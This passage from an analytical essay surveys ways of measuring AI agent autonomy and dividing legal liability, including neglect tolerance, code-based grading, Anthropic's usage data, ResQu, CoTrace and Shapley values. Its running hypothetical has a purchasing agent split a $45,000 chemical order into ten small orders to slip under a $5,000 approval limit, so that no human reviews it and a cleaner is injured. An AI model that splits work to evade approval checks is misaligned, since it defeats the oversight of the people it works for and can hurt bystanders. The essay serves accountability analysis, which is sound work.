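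By 2007, other organisations were using or citing ALFUS's terms in documents that included two ASTM International standards and a US Defense Department safety guide. The scoring method was less successful. Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *A framework for predicting the mission-specific performance of autonomous unmanned systems*, reported that despite many proposals, the field had not validated and adopted any one measure of autonomy. According to roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page, ALFUS has no agreed way to break down tasks and no standard scoring scales, so subjective criteria would influence competing companies' results. Opposing experts in a lawsuit would also have to rely on subjective criteria, and they would have more reason to choose ones that favour their side.

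### How long people can ignore a robot

A simpler approach is to time how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody is paying attention to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this neglect tolerance. Their example is a robot that travels in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or rock, then waits. The user picks a minimum acceptable effectiveness, such as a speed of progress towards the target, and the neglect time is how long the robot stays above it. A robot that manages well on open ground will have a much shorter neglect time in a forest.

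Neglect tolerance (NT) also determines how much of a person's time the robot takes up. If IE is the interaction effort, roughly the time needed to give each instruction, the robot's attention demand is

RAD = IE / (IE + NT).

Suppose the employee in the solvent case spends two minutes instructing the purchasing agent and can then ignore it for 18. The attention demand is 2/20, or 10%, so the employee could in theory run ten such agents at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out how a person could use free time to manage several robots.

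Unlike a level, that 10% comes from a ratio of two times, but it is a poor measure of the human's share of responsibility because it can change with the agent's speed. Used that way, it would assign the human $30,000 of the cleaner's damages. If the agent worked half as fast, the employee could perhaps ignore it for 36 minutes, and the human share would fall to 5.3%, or about $15,800, even though nobody had decided anything differently. Olsen and Goodrich themselves warn that slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance.

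Researchers can measure how long a robot works effectively without human attention in two ways. They can put the robot in random places with random goals and time it until its effectiveness drops. Or they can record how long real users leave it alone, which gives more accurate results because people often notice that a robot is heading into a dead end before the robot detects it. However, the second measurement depends on how much the user trusts the robot, since a nervous user who intervenes early will make the same robot look less autonomous.

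Neglect tolerance has some validation as a research tool. ALFUS includes it as a measure of human independence, and Olsen and Goodrich cite experiments that confirmed the shape of the decline in effectiveness. But those experiments were about designing better interfaces and did not address fault.

Most robotics measures are also better suited to research than to deciding legal responsibility. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) found that existing measures worked only during design or testing and that none used a system's observed behaviour, although neglect time recorded from real users is arguably an exception. It outlined a measure that would estimate a system's level of autonomy from its visible actions.

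### Reading an agent's code

Cihon and colleagues measured the autonomy of AI agents without running them. They examined applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, and graded each one on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the impact an agent could have, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
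| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Pre-configured tools | Runs code, so almost any action is possible | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible but finite | No set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
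| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

Raters can take many of the grades from particular settings. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers graded ten applications, five chosen for popularity and five for significance. Eight received the highest grade for actions, and seven never consulted the user. None received the lowest grade for actions or the highest for observability.

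Inspecting an agent's code costs little and can't harm anyone, because the agent isn't running. It can also show who chose a risky setting. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's defaults, but one, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines the agent's code to a protected container. A court would find this evidence of what a particular developer did useful, whatever grade the application received.

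The grades themselves are harder to interpret. An application can consult its user through one agent while several others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions require approval, but their three grades do not record that.

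### What a kappa of 0.30 means for two experts

The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. If *P* is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree, and *P*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance given how often the raters use each grade, then

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all five attributes it was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. Agreement on actions, observability and environment was less than substantial.

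If the three grades were equally common, two people guessing would agree a third of the time. A kappa of 0.64 would then mean that two raters agreed on 76% of applications. With a kappa of 0.30 they would agree on only 53%, so opposing experts would grade actions differently in almost half of all cases.

Disagreement in the actual sample was probably less common than that, because the final grades for actions were very uneven, with eight "higher" and two "middle". If the individual raters used the grades in the same proportions, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to agreement on about 78% of applications. But an expert who wrote "higher" every time without looking at the code would have matched the final grade for eight of the ten. The low kappa means that the raters had trouble identifying the exceptions, and lawyers are most likely to dispute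 the grade of an agent that might be an exception.

The raters struggled to score actions partly because developers can add tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. When scoring observability, they found it hard to separate logs that help a developer from information that tells a user what the agent is doing. More detailed instructions might resolve some of these difficulties. However, the raters were researchers, and experts hired by opposing sides might disagree more. The sample of ten applications was also small.

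### What people let agents do

An agent's code can't show how closely people supervise it once they are using it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) used records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from customers who build their own agents on its Claude models.

One of Anthropic's metrics is turn duration, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because it did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic doubts that greater capability alone explains the rise.

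Turn duration has a flaw similar to that of neglect tolerance. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. If output speed alone determined the length of a turn, a 45-minute turn would take 18 minutes in this mode, though the agent would do the same work with just as little supervision.

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%, which suggests that experienced users give the agent more autonomy. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they give it less.

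Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and watch the work instead, stepping in if something goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, one side's expert could cite auto-approval to argue that a deployer had handed over control, while the other side's expert cited interruptions to argue that it was supervising closely, and both would be using accurate figures about the same people.

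Anthropic had Claude score almost a million individual actions by agents its customers had built, rating each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk, though some of these actions may have been simulated. Claude used its general judgment and had no strict criteria for each number. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare actions and gives little meaning to any single score, but a court would want a single score to be meaningful.

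The choice of metric matters even more in later data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude's share was therefore about 30% for planning and 80% for execution. Those shares of the cleaner's $300,000 would be $90,000 and $240,000.

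The June study also found that the agent takes more actions per prompt for users who know the subject better. Each prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice's session and twelve in an expert's, and the experts' sessions were more likely to succeed. A long chain of unsupervised actions therefore doesn't show that the user was careless.

There is still no standard way to combine these metrics. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which researchers should evaluate agents, and gathers separate metrics for each.

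### Task length measures capability

The widely cited "time horizons" estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, do not measure autonomy, though they look as if they do. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer, harder tasks.

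The 27-hour figure is the time a skilled human would need for the task. The model may finish much sooner, and the figure doesn't measure how long anyone has left a model running. Anthropic points out in its February study that METR tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, while in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. At the time, METR put the horizon of one Claude model at nearly five hours, but the median turn in Claude Code was under a minute.

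Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can have little autonomy, and this also applies to a model with a 27-hour time horizon. Conversely, a simple script that reorders paper towels every Monday has a negligible time horizon but may run for years without anyone looking at it. Confusing time horizon with autonomy is understandable, since a model has to be capable to do long tasks alone, and Cihon and colleagues include a scale based on METR's task lengths in their survey of autonomy levels.

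A time horizon could still be relevant to the solvent case, because the more capable the model, the easier it is to argue that the developer should have foreseen that it might find a way around a spending limit. This argument concerns what the developer should have tested, and it would apply even if the agent had been closely supervised.

### Two ways to score the solvent orders

To score the solvent case by code inspection, suppose the agent orders through a tool that can fill in any supplier's web form. It runs in a container, with a limit on the number of steps. The code requires approval for orders above $5,000. The agent records its purchases in a log, which the employee can open, but the log doesn't add up related orders.

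Cihon and colleagues don't combine their grades into a total, so any formula for doing so has to be invented. In this example, each grade counts for 0, 1 or 2 points, and the developer pays 10% of the damages for each point. Both experts give the middle grade for environment and orchestration (1 point each). The developer's expert calls the ordering tool pre-configured (1), counts the approval step as partial human involvement (1) and treats the log as a dashboard for users (0). The total is 4, so the developer owes 40% of the damages, or $120,000.

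The company's expert replies that a tool that works on any supplier's site allows almost any purchase (2), that the agent consulted nobody about the solvent (2) and that keeping a log does not amount to monitoring if nobody reads it (1). This brings the total to 7 and the developer's share to $210,000. The experts have read the same code, but their figures for the developer's share differ by $90,000. Two of the three disputed points concern actions and observability, the attributes on which Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed least.

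The environment grade was never in dispute, but it has a different problem. The container protects the computer the agent runs on but not a cleaner who comes into contact with industrial solvent.

Usage data gives equally mixed results. If the solvent orders were the only ones below the limit that quarter, the employee reviewed 500 of the agent's 510 orders, or 98%, but none of the ten that led to the injury. Turn duration would misleadingly suggest that the agent was hardly autonomous, since it could place ten orders in 40 seconds, less than the median turn in Claude Code. There were also no interruptions, but only because nobody was watching.

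Scoring the actions one at a time would miss the agent's most independent decision, which was to split the order. Each of the ten orders was a routine purchase within the limit, much like the restaurant reservations that Anthropic's study places at the low end of its autonomy scale. The split is visible only to someone who looks at all ten together. Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so a score based on that kind of data could leave the decision out.

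### How the scores do on the five tests

Usage metrics based on times and counts are the most reliable, since two experts would get the same turn duration from the same records. Scores that need judgment are less reliable. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This error is serious when the dispute is about whether anyone was supervising.

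Validity is the biggest weakness, since the 98% review rate was measured over the whole quarter, not for the solvent purchase alone. Narrowing the measurement to the ten orders would help, but somebody would first have to decide that those orders belong together, which is much of what the parties are arguing about.

Usage data is more than precise enough, since experts can measure it to the second and to a tenth of a percentage point, but an exact turn duration does not give an exact share of responsibility. Under the invented points rule, the results of code inspection change the award in steps of $30,000.

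Both methods are open to manipulation. A developer could add an agent that chats with the user while other agents do the work unsupervised, which might make the application look as if it had a human in the loop. A developer could also lengthen an agent's turns by slowing it down, or shorten them by dividing its work into more turns.

Code inspection's main advantage is availability. If the developer has kept the version of the agent that placed the orders, an expert can examine it years later without recreating the events. The cleaner's lawyer would still need access to both the developer's code and the company's settings. Usage metrics, by contrast, require records of the incident, which may be missing or disputed.

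### Rough scores as evidence of care

Supporters of measurement can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that courts should use the results. A witness's estimate that a car was going between 50 and 60 miles an hour doesn't tell a jury how to divide the damages, but it helps them decide whether the driver was careless. Measurements of an agent could similarly help a jury decide what reasonable supervision would have looked like. On this view, a kappa of 0.30 justifies giving one grade little weight but not excluding the code.

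This seems right, though the facts behind a score would be more useful than the score itself. In the solvent case, the code might show who made the limit apply only to single orders. If the developer shipped the agent this way, the cleaner can argue that the design was careless. If the developer included a limit on total spending and the company switched it off, the company looks much more at fault.

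Usage data could help a jury avoid demanding too much oversight. Anthropic argues against requiring humans to approve every action, and suggests asking instead whether they are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such requirements, but its figures suggest that people can approve fewer actions and still supervise actively. In the solvent case, the company would do badly on Anthropic's question, because the employee received no alert about the ten orders and could have found them only by searching the log.

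A jury would still have to be careful about using these figures as a benchmark. The company might cite the fact that experienced users let Claude Code run without approval in over 40% of sessions, but those users are mostly writing software, which they can test before anyone relies on it. Among the customer-built agents in the February study, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Buying a hazardous chemical calls for more care than editing code, even if the two agents are equally autonomous.

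## Measuring the human's share of the outcome instead

Another approach is to measure how much each party contributed to the outcome instead of how autonomous the agent was. Unlike an autonomy score, a measured contribution bears directly on the strength of the causal connection, one of the Restatement's two factors. Contribution also has a true zero, because a person may have made no difference, and the parties' contributions can in principle add up to 100%. Measuring it could also identify approvers who click without reading. Their presence lowers an agent's autonomy level but doesn't affect what the agent does.

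*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents the most developed measure of this kind. Douer and Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, want to measure causal responsibility, as distinct from role-responsibility.

### What the human adds

ResQu is based on entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before anyone knows it. Information theory measures entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because people can nearly always predict the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

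*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose someone has to guess whether a particular order went through. With no other information, the uncertainty is *H*(*Z*), where *Z* is the outcome. If the person then learns everything the machine did, which Douer and Meyer call *Y*, the uncertainty falls to *H*(*Z*|*Y*), the average entropy that remains once *Y* is known. Douer and Meyer assume that there is no random noise inside the system, so anything the machine's behaviour leaves unexplained must come from the human. The human's share is therefore

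*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The share is 0 if the machine's behaviour determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing what the machine did doesn't help predict the outcome. When a human makes the final decision, *X*, that decision is the outcome, and the share becomes *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

### Better machines leave less for people to do

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who decides whether to engage. The operator and the machine see different evidence, and both can be wrong. Each has a "detection sensitivity", which is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average readings for targets and non-targets. The higher the sensitivity, the less often it confuses the two. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is.

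The human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

The human's share also depends on how much the operator's priorities differ from those the machine was designed for. A machine designed to avoid missing targets will raise more false alarms than an operator who mostly wants to avoid hitting civilians would accept. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough difference raises the human's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

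The formula can give the operator the same share whether the weapon attacks only with the operator's approval or attacks unless the operator vetoes it, because the operator has the same information and the final say in both cases. As Douer and Meyer acknowledge, this ignores time. An operator with three seconds to object has much less influence than one who must approve the attack before it happens. But the result supports their warning that putting a human in the loop does not by itself create meaningful human control, which in debates over weapons policy is the requirement that people have real influence over a system's consequential actions.

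The formula is awkward for a court because, other things being equal, it gives a less capable human a smaller share. A company would lower the human share by having someone who knew nothing about chemicals review its chemical purchases, although a jury would probably consider that choice careless.

### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They used the length of a rectangle on a screen to judge whether each item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's verdict. The lengths were hard to tell apart for half of the students (a sensitivity of 1) and easier for the other half (2.3). Every student worked with both a weak machine (1) and a strong one (2.3), and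 judged 100 items with each, the first 50 mainly for practice.

In the second experiment, 30 students all worked with the harder rectangles and used two strong machines. One machine was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so heavily toward avoiding missed defects that it also flagged 65% of the good items.

| Experiment | Human | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
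| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. The measured shares also correlated at 0.943 with the students' ratings of their own contribution. Both correlations are high, but they were calculated from six group averages rather than from 90 individuals. Predicted and measured shares can also be highly correlated and still differ widely. Where the model predicted 12%, the students' measured share was 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other. On the cleaner's $300,000, the difference between 12% and 46% is $102,000.

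That gap arose because the weaker students trusted themselves too much. In the first experiment, they and the strong machine together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by copying its light. Their larger share of the outcome consisted partly of mistakes. That might matter to a court, but ResQu doesn't separate useful contributions from harmful ones.

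### The employee's share in the solvent case

The following calculation is an illustration and not one of Douer and Meyer's. In the solvent case, *Y* is the agent's advice on each of the 500 reviewed orders and *X* is the employee's decision. Because the employee rejected ten of the 400 orders the agent recommended and otherwise followed its advice, 390 went through and 110 did not. The entropy of a 78% to 22% split is

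*H*(*X*) = −(0.78 × log₂ 0.78 + 0.22 × log₂ 0.22) ≈ 0.760 bits.

When the agent advised against an order, the employee always agreed, so no uncertainty remains. When it recommended one, the employee rejected it 2.5% of the time, which leaves 0.169 bits. Since 80% of the orders were of this kind,

*H*(*X*|*Y*) ≈ 0.8 × 0.169 ≈ 0.135 bits.

The employee's share is 0.135/0.760, or about 18%. That would be about $53,000 of the damages, which the building company would probably have to pay as the employer.

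But none of those 500 orders hurt anybody. The agent alone decided on purchases below the $5,000 limit, so the human share of the ten solvent orders is zero. (All ten went through, so taken alone they have no entropy and the formula gives 0/0, but in later work Douer and Meyer treat the human contribution as zero when the system alone decides.) The calculation leaves out the company's choice of the limit that kept people out of these purchases. If an expert combined all 510 orders, the human share would again be about 18%, even for a purchase that no human reviewed.

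The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the record:

| Agent's advice on 500 orders | Employee's decisions | Employee's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends 400 | Rejects 10 of the 400, otherwise follows the advice | 18% |
| Recommends 400 | Follows all the advice | 0% |
| Recommends 400 | Does the opposite every time | 0% |
| Recommends 400 | Tosses a coin for each order | About 100% |
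| Recommends all 500 | Rejects 10 | 100% |
| Recommends all 500 | Approves all 500 | Undefined |

If the agent recommended every order, its advice would not help predict which ten the employee would reject. All the variation would come from the employee, so the employee's share would be 100% even though they approved 98% of the orders. If the employee approved everything, there would be no variation to divide, and the formula would give 0/0.

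ResQu averages over many decisions and measures where the variation in them came from, which is not the same as fault. An employee who studied every order and found the agent right each time would get the same zero as one who followed its advice without reading anything. An employee who tossed a coin would get nearly the whole share. Perhaps the strangest result is that an employee who always did the opposite of what the agent advised would also get zero, because anyone who knew the advice could have predicted every decision.

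The 18% also depends on what counts as the machine's output. Suppose the agent gave a confidence rating with each recommendation, and the employee rejected exactly the ten orders with a "low" rating. An expert who recorded only the agent's yes or no would report a human share of 18%, but one who included the ratings would report zero, because the agent's output would then predict every decision.

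The formula also assumes that people's behaviour is stable. If all ten rejections came in the first half of the quarter, with the agent's advice spread evenly, the employee's share would be about 29% for the first half and zero for the second. An injury at the end of the quarter would then fall in a period when the employee was adding nothing, but the 18% average would not show this.

### Is it fair to give a compliant operator zero?

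Supporters of ResQu can defend assigning a share of zero to a human who follows advice. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies ResQu to a dairy where an operator flushes a milk tank with detergent when a sensor reports that it is empty. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. But 99.975% of the alerts are correct, and even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the tank is empty 99.775% of the time. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average and a needless inspection costs 750, so a rational operator always acts on the alert. The human share is therefore zero, although in one scenario the shift supervisor and two managers held the operator fully responsible for the lost milk.

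This is a reasonable defence of somebody who followed a very reliable machine, but it depends on which options the analyst includes. The calculation includes flushing and a 15-minute inspection, but no phone call. In that scenario, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and pointed out that the operator could have called to check. On the dairy's figures, flushing despite a suspicion has an expected cost of only about 11 shekels (0.225% of 5,040), but a phone call that settled the matter for less would still have been worth making.

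The measure can detect rubber-stamping, but using it to divide damages would also create the same moral hazard as autonomy levels if the developer bore the machine's share. A deployer could reduce its own share by telling its reviewers to accept whatever the agent recommends, because the human's share would then be zero.

### From an average to one decision

Courts usually have to judge a single event, and Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that ResQu cannot be computed for one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, they propose two other measures for cases where a human made the final decision.

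The first is the human's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one from the machine's evidence alone, one from the human's alone, and one that correctly combines the two. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's, the larger the human's share. In their example, the machine's alert alone implies a 72% chance of a real problem, while what the human saw implies 1%. The combined estimate is 8%, much closer to the human's, and the human's share is 79%.

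The second measure is how reasonable the decision was. It compares the expected value of what the person did, *U*, with that of the best available action, *U\**:

reasonableness = *e*^(*U* − *U\**).

The best action scores 1, and worse actions score less. In the example, the human dismissed the alert, and the problem turned out to be real. The decision still scores 1, because dismissing the alert was the best choice at the time, given only an 8% chance of a problem.

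Reasonableness is much closer to negligence than a share of variation is, because it depends on what the person knew and not on how things turned out. But it does not work as a percentage, because it changes with the unit of value. An action one dollar worse than the best alternative scores *e*⁻¹, or 37%, if the expert measures value in dollars, but practically zero if the expert uses cents, because it is then 100 units worse. Douer and Meyer note that most decisions score close to 0 or 1, so the measure mostly sorts them into reasonable and unreasonable.

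The solvent orders involved no human decision to score. An expert could instead score the company's decision to apply the limit to single orders, but would first need to estimate how likely it seemed at the time that the agent would split a purchase.

### Who shaped the goal

ResQu counts only decisions, such as yes or no, as a person's contribution. People who work with language models also contribute by explaining what they want. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. Their system, CoTrace, published in May, uses language models to analyse logs of conversations between a person and an AI system.

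CoTrace first identifies what the person and the AI system are trying to produce, such as a travel itinerary, and divides each message into small actions. It then lists the requirements the result has to meet, such as a rest stop after lunch, and tracks who created, revised or deleted each one. Next, it classifies each earlier action as influencing a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. For example, the AI system's question about whether the traveller gets tired could lead the person to ask for the rest stop. Finally, CoTrace adds up these influences to give each side a share for shaping the goals and a separate share for carrying them out.

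Kim and colleagues applied it to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, models contributed 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping but 96% to 99% of the execution. This gap is even wider than the one between planning and execution in Anthropic's June study of Claude Code. An expert could use the same log to put the model's share at about a fifth or at nearly everything, depending on whether they measured goal-shaping or execution.

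The researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output by hand and found them more than 90% accurate. Ten people reviewed CoTrace's analyses of their own conversations and, on average, rated the agreement with their own view above 4 out of 5. These results are decent evidence that CoTrace extracts goals and influences correctly, but they don't show that its percentages measure responsibility. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not ground-truth measures of responsibility.

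Surprisingly, autonomous agents introduced a smaller share of the requirements than chat systems did. In data analysis, agents introduced 5.56% and chat systems 47.03%. The figures were 5.33% and 33.11% for academic writing, and 18.35% and 37.74% for planning. The conversations came from different collections, so differences between the tasks or users could explain part of the gap. But the pattern was similar in a simulation that used the same tasks in both settings. When an agent had to send a message before using any tool, it contributed to 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% when it could act without one.

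So an agent that acts more freely can have a smaller measured share, because it discusses less. The purchasing agent could have split the solvent order without discussing it first and then reported ten completed purchases, which CoTrace might well count as execution. Even if CoTrace counted the split as a new requirement, the company might have specified 19 others. A simple count would then give the agent 5%, or $15,000, although the injury came from the requirement it added.

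Vague instructions lower the human's share. When Kim and colleagues had simulated users give only loose directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 30.65% to 69.64%. If the developer were held responsible for the assistant's share, a company using the agent could reduce its own liability by giving careless instructions.

CoTrace is probably more useful for finding relevant parts of a long log than for producing percentages. In a small test, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used it to review how students had relied on AI for an assignment. It helped them find the relevant parts of the conversations, but one gave a student a grade of 0 while the other left the same student's grade at 100. Ye (2026) similarly argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that such traces are evidence for decisions about accountability but cannot determine who is responsible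 when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm.

### Taking away someone else's options

Neither ResQu nor CoTrace accounts for the agent having prevented the employee from reviewing the purchase. A measure from research on robots and traffic comes closer. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. It compares the movements that would let the pedestrian avoid a collision with those that would have been available if the robot had behaved as people normally expect. If the expected behaviour would have left the pedestrian 100 safe movements and the actual behaviour left 40, the robot's score is 0.6, for a 60% reduction. A robot that leaves more safe movements than expected gets a negative score.

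George and colleagues designed the measure for bodies that share a physical space, so it applies to purchasing only by analogy. Normally, the employee could have approved or rejected a $45,000 order. After the agent split the order, the employee could do neither, which would be a reduction of 100%. This figure describes what the agent did wrong better than its 18% share of the quarter's decisions. The measure also requires a judgment about what was normally expected. For example, whether the company's per-order limit reduced the employee's options depends on whether a careful company would have limited the total as well.

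### Developer and deployer

The larger difficulty is that the cleaner's damages have to be divided between companies. ResQu divides an outcome only between a human and a machine, so it does not determine who pays the machine's share.

Adding the two companies to the formula as separate parties would not help. The agent's design and the $5,000 limit were presumably the same all quarter, and something that never changes has no entropy, so both companies' shares would be zero however careless their choices were. An expert could get variation by pooling records from many companies with different limits, but the limit's share would then depend on which companies were sampled. CoTrace has a similar gap, because it compares the contributions of the two sides in a conversation, and the developer and the manager who set the limit might not have taken part.

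A measure from computer science can treat each company's choice as a separate cause, and it applies to single events. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility as

1 / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, and each voter has a degree of 1.

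Those six degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on how the analyst models the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Suzy 1 and Billy 0.

The solvent case has the same structure. Suppose the employee would have approved the full $45,000 order, as the record suggests. To prevent the injury, the employee would have had to reject the order, and either the developer would have had to stop the agent from splitting orders or the company would have had to limit the total. In a simple model of these three choices, the developer, the company and the employee each have a degree of 1/2. If the model also includes the fact that the employee never reviewed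 the order, the developer and the company each have a degree of 1 and the employee, like Billy, has a degree of 0.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the degree of responsibility for overlooking how many of the relevant combinations a party belongs to. It instead uses the Shapley value, which is calculated by adding the parties to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each party for the orders in which its arrival makes the difference. The shares add up to 100%, so this method can divide a loss between a developer and a deployer.

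In the simple model of the solvent case, a group can prevent the injury only if it includes the employee and at least one of the two companies. If the three join the group one at a time, the employee's joining makes prevention possible in four of the six possible sequences, and each company's does in one, so the employee's share is two-thirds and each company's is one-sixth. If the building company also bears the employee's share, it would owe $250,000 and the developer $50,000. If the employee would have rejected the full order, either company could have prevented the injury alone, and each would owe $150,000. The amount the developer owes therefore differs by $100,000 depending on how the employee would have responded to the full order, which never arrived.

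Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" also accounts for what each party knew, or should have known, before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose that the developer, after seeing its agent split orders in tests, should have expected a 60% chance of this happening, and the building company only 10%. If each company could have prevented the injury alone, their degrees of blame would be 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing the damages in that proportion, which Chockler and Halpern do not propose, would cost the developer about $257,000 and the building company about $43,000. If the building company should have expected 30%, it would pay $100,000, even though both companies and the agent had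 done the same things.

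## The argument that autonomy is not a single quantity

People who assign AI systems autonomy levels or scores assume that autonomy is a single quantity. Many researchers who study automation reject that assumption. They argue that autonomy has several dimensions, like the size of a company, which may have large sales but a small staff. On this view, even better measurement would not give courts a single number for autonomy that they could use to apportion responsibility.

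Recent data on AI agents gives this view some support. In the CoTrace study, autonomous agents introduced a smaller share of the requirements than chat systems did. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than less experienced users but interrupt the agent more often.

### Four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens make the classic version of the argument in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divide a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

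They use a ten-point scale for decisions. The computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object. At level 8 it acts and informs the human only if asked, and at level 10 it ignores the human. One of their examples is a missile-defence system that is highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and choosing a response, but leaves the launch to a person.

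The purchasing agent in the solvent case also has an uneven profile:

| Function | Orders above $5,000 | Orders below $5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Agent checks stock and prices | Agent checks stock and prices |
| Analysing information | Agent compares suppliers | Agent compares suppliers |
| Selecting a decision | Agent recommends, employee decides | Agent decides |
| Carrying out the action | Agent places the order | Agent places the order |

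The columns differ only in the employee's decision. On the ten-point scale, decisions on large orders are at about level 5, and those on small orders are at about level 8 if the employee can look them up in a log. Suppose an expert scores the other three functions at 8 in both columns. The average is then 7.25 for large orders and 8 for small ones, a gap of less than one point, even though a person reviewed the large orders and nobody saw the small ones.

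### Being able to act alone and being allowed to

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. An experienced accountant whose manager approves every entry has only self-sufficiency, while a trainee left alone with the accounts has only self-directedness.

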